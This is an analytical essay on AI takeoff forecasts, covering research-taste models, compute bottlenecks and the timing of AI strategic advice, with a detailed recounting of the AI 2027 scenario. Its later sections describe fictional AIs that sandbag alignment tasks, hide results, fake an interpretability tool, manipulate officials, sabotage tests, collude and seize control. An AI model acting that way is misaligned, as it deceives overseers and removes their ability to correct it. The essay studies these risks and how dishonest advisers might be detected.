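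No benchmark shows how much research taste an automated coder will have. Kokotajlo checked his settings at the point in his simulation where AI makes coding ten times faster. The AI's taste at that point equals that of the median researcher at an AI company, which seemed about right to him. The forecasters also assumed that if coding ability improves quickly, taste probably will too. This assumption is part of the reason that a short wait for the coder tends to go with a short wait for the researcher in their model.

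Taste matters so much in the model because it multiplies the value of every experiment. As Lifland explained to AXRP, an AI with five times better taste gets five times as much out of the same computing power. This creates a loop in which better taste leads to better software, and better software leads to an AI with better taste. Two quantities determine whether the loop speeds up:

- m is the number of factors of ten by which research effort grows, through better taste, for each tenfold gain in software efficiency.
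- β is the number of factors of ten by which the total stock of past research must grow to produce that tenfold gain. It is higher when new ideas are harder to find.

If m is greater than β, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even with no extra chips and no further improvement in coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Ignoring the eventual limits of intelligence, the ratio between the lengths of successive doublings is

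b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, β was 0.315 and m was 0.248. This made b about 1.2, so each doubling took about 20% longer than the last. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the last. Doublings got faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model.

The AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The old estimate followed from the guess about human-only years. The new one is based on how quickly AI had gone from the level of a typical person to that of the best on other measures. This is better than a guess, but it may still overstate how quickly taste improves. People tend to track AI's progress on skills that are easy to score, which also makes those skills easier to train.

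Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about this rate, which they call the slope. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland called the slope by far the most important setting for what happens after coding is automated. Replacing Kokotajlo's slope with Lifland's, and changing nothing else, lengthened the time between automated coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

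By a rough calculation, raising the slope from 2.1 to 3.0 turns a process that needs more chips to keep going into one that sustains itself. In the model, m rises in proportion to the slope. If Lifland's December value of 0.248 for m goes with a slope of 2.1, a slope of 3.0 raises m to about 0.354, which is above his β of 0.315. This lowers b to 0.93, so each doubling takes 7% less time than the last instead of 20% more. The calculation assumes that Kokotajlo's other settings match Lifland's, which they may not.

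More evidence could narrow this disagreement, but there is little so far. Lifland said on AXRP that the rate at which AI's taste improves "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least". He suggested testing how well AIs predict experiment outcomes or come up with research ideas, and thought they were already good enough, or soon would be, for such tests to be useful. He was very uncertain how long it would take to get from automated coder to superintelligence, with a median of two years and an 80th percentile of around ten.

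### Accounts without a coding stage

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the takeoff in Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model as gradual. In it, early systems such as the coding assistant Codex speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and near-human systems eventually do most of the work. The model has no milestone for a superhuman coder or superhuman researcher.

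The model estimates how much effective compute an AI needs to do 20% of the tasks in software and hardware research, and how much more it needs to do all of them. The share of tasks that AI can do at any moment and the computing power available for experiments and for running AIs determine how much research gets done. This research improves the software, which raises effective compute, so AI can do more of the tasks.

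Epoch AI programmed the model and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which lets readers change the settings and see the results of 10,000 simulations. With Davidson's original settings, the model gave 2040 as the date for AGI. Computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that updating the model moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

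Davidson's model gives the percentage of tasks that AI does, but not which tasks they are. At 60%, AI might do all the coding and none of the planning, or a bit more than half of each. Davidson therefore did not have to guess whether coding or research taste would be harder to automate. But the model can't be used to estimate how long people will keep choosing the experiments, which is when they could most easily see where the research was heading.

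METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) takes a similar approach, without treating coding and taste separately. If computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates, the model projects that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by 2035 and that research output will grow 300 to 3,000 times, even if AI research is never fully automated. If METR is right, most of the acceleration could come before a superhuman researcher exists. The projected date depends most on how fast ideas become harder to find and how quickly automation spreads from one task to the next. METR also considers its estimates of algorithmic progress highly uncertain.

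Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, left out the coding stage for another reason. His key milestone in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is an automated AI researcher that can do a human researcher's whole job, so his scenario has no period in which AI writes all the code while people control the research agenda. He thought this milestone was plausible by 2027 and expected huge numbers of copies to then compress about a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

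Aschenbrenner's sequence resembles the 15% case in *AI 2027*, in which the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The difference in calendar time is small, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expected their coding stage to last only about four months. The difference matters more if humans alone would need a long time to complete that stage, or if AI speeds up research only a little. The stage could then last a year or two, and the arrival of automated coding could give a government a warning that it would not get in Aschenbrenner's sequence.

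### Whether experiment compute caps the speed-up

The most common objection to all of these accounts is that experiments need chips, and an AI that writes code instantly does not produce more chips. The AI Futures Project accepts this objection for coding. Lifland recalled on AXRP that if research taste stays at today's level, even unlimited coding speeds up research by only about 15 times in the model. The dispute is over how much better taste can make up for the shortage of chips.

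Kokotajlo and Lifland did allow for the shortage when they estimated the researcher's multiplier of 25. A researcher who works 30 times faster has only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. To estimate the effect, they asked AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their current compute. The median answer in this very small poll was 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies uses more compute, and then extended the estimate to a thirtyfold cut. The table applies their formula to other answers.

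| Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed with a thirtieth | Speed-up from working 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (median answer) | 47% | 14 |
| 40% (Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate) | 26% | 8 |
| 20% (lowest answer) | 9% | 3 |
| 10% | 3% | 1 |

The forecasters published 22% and a speed-up of 7 for their own estimate, slightly less than the formula gives. In the last row, research slows in exact proportion to compute, and faster researchers add nothing. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on a number that the forecasters took from a few informal answers and adjusted by judgment.

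The estimate rises from 7 to about 26 after multiplying by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one, and by roughly a half because they would all be alike. A separate survey of five current and former employees of leading AI companies led to 24 after similar adjustments. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5.

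Some critics appeal to Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole can go. They argue that if gathering human data takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot shorten it, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this argument holds only if researchers keep doing the same work. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, but an AI picks experiments that are each five times as informative. Progress is then five times faster, although Amdahl's law would seem to allow only a twofold speed-up. The reply is sound, but it depends on such experiments existing and on an AI being able to recognise them in advance.

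The best evidence that choosing better experiments speeds up research comes from differences between people. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of theirs, to compare a company made up entirely of its best people with one made up of its median people. The median answer was that the company of the best would progress 6.25 times faster. Better choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. AI companies also pay their top researchers enormous salaries, which would make little sense if progress depended almost entirely on compute. But the best researchers may look better than they are, because companies give them more chips.

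This evidence is more useful for the step from coder to researcher than for later steps, because a superhuman researcher only has to match the best human's research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland also assumed that taste could improve at least 1,000-fold beyond the best human, but they supported this only with analogies and general arguments about the limits of human brains.

Economists frame the dispute in terms of r, the number of times AI's research ability doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. If r stays above 1, progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave about 4, although the AI Futures Project later reported that their model had used 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI thought r was probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiment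 compute and data. They expected any acceleration to end before software became ten times more efficient.

Kokotajlo and Lifland thought Davidson's estimate was too low because he mainly measured how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results. New algorithms can also do things that the old ones could not do with any amount of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland pointed out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubled his estimate to allow for this, but they thought he should have raised it more. The chess example shows that such jumps happen, but not how often they happen in AI research. They are also much harder to measure than savings in compute.

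The AI Futures Project's own later model gives the sceptics some support. With Lifland's median settings, m divided by β is about 0.79, so better taste alone would not keep progress accelerating. Unlike r, this ratio leaves out any further help from coding.

Davidson lowered his estimate but still took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, he and Daniel Eth argued that sceptics focus too much on how slowly companies can build better chips, since better software can make AI far more capable on existing chips.

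Time could also be a bottleneck, even for a company with plenty of chips and researchers, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report which argues that such limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI research is fully automated. The AI Futures Model includes a penalty of this kind for coding, where having 100 times as many coders helps about as much as having the same number work ten times faster. But it assumes that experiment compute will be the main bottleneck, and Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he wanted to think more about limits on serial speed.

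Lifland thought the model's forecast for the period after coding is automated was, if anything, too slow. A company with almost unlimited AI labor could move to research that needs fewer chips, and AI could help design and produce more chips. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, he therefore raised the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, but he raised the one-year chance only from 26% to 30%.

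A shortage of compute would probably delay the step from coder to researcher rather than permanently prevent it. If the shortage held the multiplier at 2 throughout, the four years of human-only work in *AI 2027* would take two calendar years instead of about four months.

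## From automated research to expertise in politics and strategy

A superhuman AI researcher is defined only by its skill at AI research. It could replace every researcher at an AI company and still misjudge whether a rival government will keep a promise. Forecasters who expect AIs to gain political judgment within months of reaching this level make one of two assumptions. In *AI 2027*, AIs that excel at research find ways to train the skills they still lack. In the AI Futures Model, general ability rises along with research ability, so an AI far enough ahead in research is also an expert in nearly everything else.

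### How the AIs in *AI 2027* learn other skills

In the ending of the AI Futures Project's story where nobody slows down, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the superhuman researcher in August, the superintelligent researcher in November and superintelligence in December. That leaves the AIs four months after August to master whatever they still lack in politics and diplomacy. The story has no separate stage for an AI that only matches human experts in every field.

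The preparation starts in March, when Agent-3 has taken over coding and the company uses it to produce tasks that train Agent-3's weak skills, such as research taste and large-scale coordination. In one kind of task, a thousand copies of Agent-3 share a few hundred chips and work together on some research problems, and they get a higher score for more impressive progress.

The company also uses a method called iterated distillation and amplification. The company lets the AI think for much longer than usual, or runs many copies on the same problem, and keeps only the best answers. It then trains a new model to produce equally good answers quickly and with less computation, and repeats the process with that model. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned this way.

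Picking the best answers is easy when a program passes its tests or a game has a winner, but political advice needs a judge. *AI 2027* supposes that by early 2027 the models can judge subjective work well enough for the method to improve many other skills. The step from research to politics depends heavily on this assumption. If the judge prefers advice that sounds wise, each round will produce advice that sounds wiser but may not be. Even in the scenario, Agent-3 still agrees with its users' political views whenever it knows them, after months of testing.

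Better learning algorithms help too. Today's language models seem to need far more data and computing power than people do to reach the same level. In the story, thousands of copies of Agent-3 narrow this gap until their successor, Agent-4, is about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than a human brain. Learning more from each example would matter more for diplomacy than for coding, because a company can keep generating new programming problems, but there have been few arms-control treaties to learn from.

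Part of the lag comes from the company's priorities. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project gives three reasons why the AIs are so good at AI research: the company focuses on it, has plenty of its own code to train them on, and can easily check whether code works. A company that cared more about statecraft could shift its effort, but it would have no comparable collection of good and bad decisions to train them on.

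### Skill ratings and the story's dates

The AI Futures Project's website for the story has a dashboard that updates as the reader scrolls. It rates the AIs of each period from amateur through professional to superhuman on skills including coding, politics and forecasting.

The ratings are rough. For mid-2025 the dashboard put coding at the bottom of the professional range, the level of a below-average programmer who still makes a living from it. A programmer who constantly used AI tools objected that agents were useless on real codebases, and one of the authors was inclined to lower the rating towards amateur. A professional rating would mean even less in politics, since governments already have plenty of below-average advisers.

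In the written story, Agent-3 is a superhuman coder in March 2027, but its advice on company strategy is "not yet superhuman" in June. By December, the AIs surpass people at everything, so strategy becomes superhuman more than three months but at most nine months after coding. The authors thought the year's progress could plausibly be five times slower or faster. Slower progress would make the lag 15 to 45 months, and faster progress would make it less than two.

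For part of that time, the leading AI may be excellent at research but mediocre at politics. In the ending where the company slows down, its staff catch Agent-4 working against them and lock the memory its copies share. When a reader asked why such a capable AI had let this happen, one of the authors replied that its abilities might plausibly be uneven, and that it might not be good enough at corporate politics to get the outcome it wanted.

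AI forecasting might become useful to leaders before other political skills do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander imagined AIs moderately better than the best human forecasters. People could ask them whether an arms race would end well, or what would follow from a particular bargain with China. Forecasting is easier to train than diplomacy because many questions have an answer within weeks and anyone can score the predictions. But a leader choosing between two policies needs a forecast for each, and only the forecast for the chosen policy can be checked against events.

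### The gap in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model includes a stage for broad expertise, TED-AI, but it does not simulate political skill. It tracks coding and research taste, then uses a rough rule to convert research ability into general ability, so political skill cannot stall in the model while research ability rises. According to the AI Futures Project, the model also implicitly assumes that training data improves in proportion to algorithms. That is plausible for code, which AIs can write and test in any quantity, but much less plausible for statecraft.

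*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives a median takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, of about one year for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland. The step from SAR to TED-AI falls within that period, so its median length cannot exceed those figures. It is probably much shorter, because the period also includes the steps from coder to researcher and from TED-AI to superintelligence. Individual simulations vary widely. In some, superintelligence follows the superhuman researcher within months, while in others progress fizzles out until the company gets more chips.

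Little evidence bears directly on the TED-AI dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their automated coder forecasts earlier and also moved their TED-AI dates about a year and a half earlier, though the new evidence was mainly about coding, not diplomacy. Kokotajlo had written in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on the date of automated coding, and that he expected little new evidence about takeoff within the year.

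In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%, if no one deliberately slows development much. All of them also thought a SAR was likely in 2027. At the top of the range, AI will probably master both AI research and nearly all other white-collar work by the end of 2027, with little time between the two.

Most of the simple methods behind that update extend trends in research taste, in how much AI helps staff and in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates, and they forecast no further than the SAR. A toy model by Tom Davidson reaches superintelligence in around a year, but only if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. To forecast beyond the SAR, the team mainly used the AI Futures Model, keeping the simulations that matched METR's new estimate of how much AI already speeds up progress. The chance of TED-AI before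 2028 therefore still depends on the model's rough rule for converting research ability into general ability.

### Ryan Greenblatt's earlier coder and later expert

In spring 2026, Greenblatt expected automated coding somewhat sooner than Lifland did, but TED-AI later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* sets out his reasons ("SWE" stands for software engineering). His median for "AI R&D parity" was early 2031. At parity, a company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. His median for TED-AI was about three and a half years later, or around mid-2034.

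He nevertheless expected the step to take only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. The figures differ because each stage might take a very long time. Suppose there are two stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, but there is only a 36% chance that both take one year, so the median for finishing both is 11 years. The median times for finishing the first stage and finishing both are therefore ten years apart, even though the second stage usually takes one year. Subtracting a SAR median from a TED-AI median can exaggerate the gap in the same way.

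The table compares estimates of the time from automated research to broader expertise.

| Forecast | Step | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, ending without a slowdown | SAR to ASI | 4 months |
| Kokotajlo | SAR to TED-AI | At most about 12 months |
| Lifland | SAR to TED-AI | At most about 24 months |
| Greenblatt | AI R&D parity to TED-AI | About 21 months |

Greenblatt's 21 months are not quite comparable with the other figures. He measures from parity, a somewhat easier milestone than the SAR, and he also requires a TED-AI to beat human experts in every reasonably important research field where the work can be done remotely. Both differences lengthen his gap, so he and Lifland may disagree less about the length of this step than their TED-AI dates suggest.

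He expects a delay because AI's judgment improves slowly where companies cannot easily train it. On some software tasks, bad decisions do little harm because an AI can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until it passes them. He thinks performance falls most sharply when the AI can no longer check its own work, even if the company can still check the results during training.

In Greenblatt's own trials, AIs made much more progress on software projects than on AI research. With an hour or two of written guidance, they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects that were easy to test. On an AI research problem where people had already made most of the easy improvements, an AI made a few days' to just over a week's progress. It was bad at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. The difference may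 not be typical, because these were a few informal trials that one person ran and judged, and the research problem was hard to improve on.

Greenblatt thinks taste comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field. He thinks it does not transfer well between fields. He also guesses that pretraining improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. If he is right, learning to choose good machine-learning experiments would do little to help an AI tell when a foreign minister is bluffing. He allows that pretraining might improve especially fast in 2026, which could remove some of the delay.

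Greenblatt also forecasts parity in everything needed to build AI and win wars, including strategy, tactics and logistics, with a median of late 2034. But this milestone requires factories that run without people, so AI could be good at strategy years earlier. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose idea of parity he borrowed, put parity in AI research in early 2030 and parity in AI production in mid-2032. Her production milestone does not include conflict.

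Greenblatt described his numbers as unstable, and he published them before the METR estimate that led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward in November.

### The slow view

AI academics surveyed in 2023 put broad expertise decades later. According to the AI Futures Project, their median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every human occupation. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so ability alone cannot explain the 69-year difference. The answers also depended heavily on whether the survey gave a year and asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by then, or gave a probability and asked for the year. The project concludes that most experts have not thought deeply about the question.

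Unlike the TED-AI test, both milestones require AI to be good at diplomacy and political advice. But their dates also depend on the last task or occupation that AI masters, so AI could give expert political advice well before 2047 even if the academics are right.

The academics answered before the rapid progress in coding that led Kokotajlo and Lifland to move their forecasts earlier. That progress is weaker evidence about political judgment, where answers are much harder to check. In December 2025, Kokotajlo himself gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

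### Whether better research can make up for slow feedback

The main reason to expect AI's strategic judgment to lag behind its research ability is that feedback on strategy is slow and incomplete. An AI company can run a million coding tests overnight. A government that signs a treaty may wait ten years to find out whether it worked, and even a million copies of the best AI researcher could not shorten that wait. The government also never finds out what would have happened without the treaty.

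In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought two of AI's weaknesses were especially likely to be real obstacles: AIs need too much data, and they do not keep learning on the job as people do. But he was not sure companies had to fix either before AI could dramatically speed up AI research. Agents in use around the world could pool what they learned, and the company could update its model regularly. He expected AI to overcome these weaknesses soon after it had sped up research.

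Pooling experience would help AIs much more with coding than with statecraft. Thousands of agents can share what they learn from fixing bugs, but no government will let thousands of agents practice diplomacy by negotiating real treaties. AIs may therefore not develop good strategic judgment until they can learn from far fewer examples. If so, it would come after automated research, as *AI 2027* expects, and how long after would depend on how hard it is to make AIs learn that efficiently.

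Statesmen learn from history and a single career, which shows that political skill can be learned from limited experience. Alexander treats persuasion and politics as ordinary skills that AIs can learn, and doubts that the best humans are near the limit. He argues that if Bill Clinton's charisma were the maximum possible, many gifted people would be bunched just below his level, but Clinton stands out. This is a good reason to think an AI could become more persuasive than any human, but it does not show how long that would take.

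Persuasion also gives much faster feedback than policy does, because a listener may agree within minutes but a policy may take years to fail. An AI could therefore learn to persuade people to adopt a strategy long before it learned to choose a good one, and leaders might mistake its persuasiveness for good judgment.

How a company trains its superhuman researcher would be an important clue to how soon the AI could gain political judgment. Research taste, like political judgment, has scarce data and slow feedback, although an experiment takes days or months to show results and a treaty can take decades. If the AI acquired research taste through a general method of learning from few examples, political judgment might follow quickly. If it needed huge numbers of small experiments to score its choices, the method would not carry over, because nobody can try out a treaty on a small scale.

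Companies could still train AIs on substitutes, such as war games, forecasting questions and historical decisions meant to be new to the model. But war games reward whatever their designers think would work, and the model may already know how the historical decisions turned out.

Even if superhuman researchers solved the training problem within a month, a government would still have to decide whether to believe them. The new AI adviser could quickly build a track record on substitute tasks, but building one on real treaties would take as long as it does for people.

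## When the scenarios let AI advise leaders

In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American government starts asking an AI for strategic advice within about a month after the leading company deploys one that can outdo human experts. In one ending the AI deserves the government's trust, and in the other its successor kills nearly everyone. In both, the officials who take the advice have little way of telling whether the AI is trustworthy.

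The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5, except in the ending where the company slows down, abandons Agent-4 and starts a new line with Safer-1.

### Advice before the October vote

In the AI Futures Project's account, OpenBrain's managers are the first leaders to take advice from AI. They begin using Agent-3 for strategy in June 2027, three months after it takes over coding. Its advice covers how to divide the company's resources and handle the government. The managers are sceptical at first, but Agent-3 gradually builds a good record on short-term decisions. It helps less with decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate, because its answers tend to be what people want to hear.

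This is a sensible way to adopt an adviser, since the managers rely most on the advice they can check. But good advice on small decisions is weak evidence that advice on the biggest ones will be good. When staff ask Agent-3 about the AI race itself, it mentions serious theoretical concerns but reassures them that current methods seem to be working, which most of OpenBrain already believes. A president who asked the same model whether to slow down would probably have received an answer that matched his own opinion.

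The president relies on human advisers during these months. In February he puts off any major action, such as nationalizing OpenBrain, because his advisers from the tech industry oppose it. By May he has seen an early version of Agent-3 at a briefing. In August he worries that the AIs are flattering him, as people did before they betrayed him. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient.

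By then the president and his officials have made several decisions that are hard to undo. After China steals Agent-2 in February, he orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. In August the White House tightens chip export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. It also makes contingency plans to give OpenBrain the data centers of smaller American AI companies, and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers. Diplomats consider a treaty, but officials would rather widen America's lead, and Chinese approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

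OpenBrain gives AI control over operations before anyone in government asks it about strategy. By September, Agent-4, the superhuman researcher, handles the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily work. Agent-3, which monitors it, then finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks, though not at most other work. This suggests that Agent-4 has been putting some of its ability into doing those tasks badly.

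A whistleblower leaks a memo about these findings in October, and a new committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Worried researchers want to stop. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests continuing at almost full speed with more safety training and monitoring. All the advice the committee hears comes from humans, although AI supplied some of the evidence.

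The vote comes seven months after the superhuman coder and two months after the superhuman researcher. (The story's table of milestones dates the researcher to August, although it first appears in the September chapter.) The two endings begin with opposite 6–4 votes, so if two members changed sides, the story would follow the other ending.

### The race ending

When the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain adjusts Agent-4's written rules and retrains it a little. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 keeps the same aims. It designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

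By November, Agent-5 has read the company's internal messages and is better at office politics than any group of people. It works out what evidence would make the committee stop it, ensures that none appears, and produces other evidence to reassure the committee. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives the right answer in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. Testing the tool carefully would therefore make staff more confident in a false result.

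In the same month, China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning, and he agrees with them. He still takes advice from people, but Agent-5 has shaped their beliefs about the risks. An AI can therefore influence a strategic decision before any head of government consults it.

Cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5 in December. They talk to it through a charismatic video avatar, and most of them use it for hours every day. Within a few months it is a trusted advisor to most senior officials. Some people refuse to use it, and rivals who do use it outperform them, so even an official who suspects Agent-5 is under pressure to use it.

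Most of the advice is excellent, which makes the harmful part hard to spot. Agent-5 plays down arguments for actions that would go against its interests and quietly arranges favours between politicians. A few critics notice, but their evidence is circumstantial. By mid-2028 the authorities accept almost all of its recommendations. It convinces the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and commanders drop their reluctance to take people out of the loop. In Beijing, Chinese AIs make the same argument about America.

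One of the reassurances is true. OpenBrain produces a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, showing that Agent-5 would always refuse malicious requests. The company then releases it to the public. But the safety case covers only misuse by people, and the danger comes from Agent-5's own goals. A government could easily take a sound argument about misuse as a reason to trust the AI's advice.

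In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both populations but serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it releases biological weapons. The AI Futures Project puts the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027, the same month senior officials first get to consult Agent-5, a superhuman adviser.

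According to the AI Futures Project, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already believed it was safe and had other things to worry about, including voters, jobs and China. This is plausible, and it means that leaders could mistakenly come to trust an AI well before it is good at strategy.

### The slowdown ending

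When the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain first looks for proof that Agent-4 has been lying. It brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which makes its team of experts five times as large. They isolate copies of Agent-4 saved at different dates and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for people to understand, but they contradict one another when the researchers ask detailed follow-up questions. With the help of a new lie detector, the team discovers that Agent-4 had been hiding results to use in making its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

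The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that staff can read. It speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Its aims are no better than Agent-4's, but any substantial plotting would show up in its reasoning. The company uses Safer-1 to try many training methods and compares the thoughts each one produces with the behaviour the company wanted. By January 2028 it has Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning staff can read.

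The AI Futures Project imagines Safer-3 advising leaders on strategy in February 2028. It is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, which is roughly the TED-AI standard. OpenBrain's chief executive consults it on most of his decisions, and the president asks it about geopolitics. Its 400,000 copies think at 75 times human speed and always have finished reports on the hundred questions that leaders seem most likely to ask next.

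When the leaders ask Safer-3, by now a superhuman adviser, how to proceed, it sets out three options for America: hold back and let China overtake it, race for an overwhelming advantage at the risk of war, or make a deal. Safer-3 thinks more time would reduce the remaining risk of losing control of later AIs, which favors a deal. The president still makes the decision, and he chooses the riskier course of racing after consulting his human advisers and the committee.

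He and his officials also make major decisions before Safer-3 exists. In November the president effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. In December diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project with China and an international regulator. According to the AIs available then, a fairly strict monitoring system could work if each country helped design and install the other's equipment. Neither government trusts this technical advice enough to act on it, and neither wants to be seen giving in, so they do nothing.

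Safer-4, a superintelligence, arrives in April. It turns out to be loyal, but its overseers have less reason to believe this than they had with Safer-2, because they can no longer keep up with its work and AIs wrote most of the safety case and the tests. If it had been disloyal, the researchers would not have found out until too late, so the American government is lucky that its trust in Safer-4 is correct.

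Two months later, American negotiators at a summit wear earpieces so that Safer-4 can advise them. The Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on their laptops. In practice the AIs steer the negotiations on both sides.

DeepCent-2 is secretly working for itself. DeepCent had heard about Agent-4 and suspected that its own model had the same problem, but it could not slow down without falling further behind. It chose an alignment method that was supposed to work quickly without making the model less capable. China's leaders were wary at first, but they came to trust their AIs after seeing them do useful work in government and the military and produce a great deal of evidence that they were trustworthy.

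Safer-4 suspects the truth, and American diplomats pass on the warning. They offer to prove it if China gives them access to DeepCent-2, but Chinese leaders take the offer for a trick. The Americans then propose tests that China could run on its own computers. China has older models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has sabotaged the tests. An honest and highly capable adviser's accurate warning does no good because Chinese leaders have no reason to believe a rival's AI. The two AIs later make a private bargain, and around 2030 they help bring down the Chinese government.

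An adviser's honesty also depends on whom it works for. In November 2027 the committee lets every member see the others' conversations with the AI, so that nobody can secretly get its help in plotting against a colleague. Before the 2028 election it gives both major parties the same access to Safer-3, partly because members fear being exposed if they don't. *AI 2027* warns that whoever controls such an AI could keep it from opponents or have it give them subtly bad advice. A candidate outside the committee would therefore need to know who controls the AI as well as whether it does what its controllers want.

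### How quickly advice follows the research milestones

The table measures each event from the superhuman coder in March 2027 and the superhuman researcher in August 2027.

| Event in *AI 2027* | Date | After the coder | After the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain starts using Agent-3 for strategy | June 2027 | 3 months | 2 months before |
| Committee votes on Agent-4 | October 2027 | 7 months | 2 months |
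| Race ending: senior officials consult Agent-5 | December 2027 | 9 months | 4 months |
| Slowdown ending: president consults Safer-3 | February 2028 | 11 months | 6 months |
| Slowdown ending: AIs steer the summit | June 2028 | 15 months | 10 months |
| Race ending: officials accept almost all of Agent-5's recommendations | Mid-2028 | About 15 months | About 10 months |

Slowing down delays superhuman advice to the government by only two months, and in both endings the leaders largely defer to AI by the middle of 2028. The delay is short partly because OpenBrain takes over its competitors' computing power. A company that rebuilt its models without that extra computing power would presumably take longer. The endings differ much more in what OpenBrain did during the previous four months than in when leaders get advice.

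Leaders in both endings start using the AI almost as soon as it is good enough. If real governments did the same, a forecast date for TED-AI would be a fair estimate of when they will start taking strategic advice from superhuman AI. But governments might start much earlier with a weaker AI, as OpenBrain's managers do eight months before Safer-3.

### Which evidence could expose a dishonest adviser

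Most of the evidence for trusting the AI in *AI 2027* would look the same whether or not the AI was honest. Agent-5 gives good advice because that is how it gains influence. It passes checks by a monitoring system that it largely designed. It causes no disaster for months because it is waiting until it is sure to win.

How far a test should change a leader's mind depends on how much more often honest AIs pass it than dishonest ones. Suppose that a president thinks an AI is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and that it passes a test which 95% of honest AIs and 90% of dishonest AIs would pass. The chance that it is honest is now

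0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Ten such tests would raise the figure only to about 63%, even if their results were independent. They would not be, because an AI that can fool one test can probably fool similar ones. A single test that only 20% of dishonest AIs could pass would raise the figure to 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show why China's leaders can collect a lot of evidence about DeepCent-2 and learn very little from it.

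OpenBrain's interrogation of Agent-4 is a much better test. Without talking to one another, copies of the AI can describe the same past research consistently if they are honest, but if they are lying they have to invent details and will invent different ones. The method also works when the AI is smarter than its questioners, as long as they know enough to ask good follow-up questions.

This method would work less well on advice about a treaty. Honest copies might disagree because the question is uncertain, and dishonest copies might agree without communicating because they share a hidden goal. Agent-4's isolated copies did coordinate on the simplest lie, that their work was too complicated to explain. A government could use the method to check what an adviser has done, but not whether the adviser is sincere about a rival's intentions.

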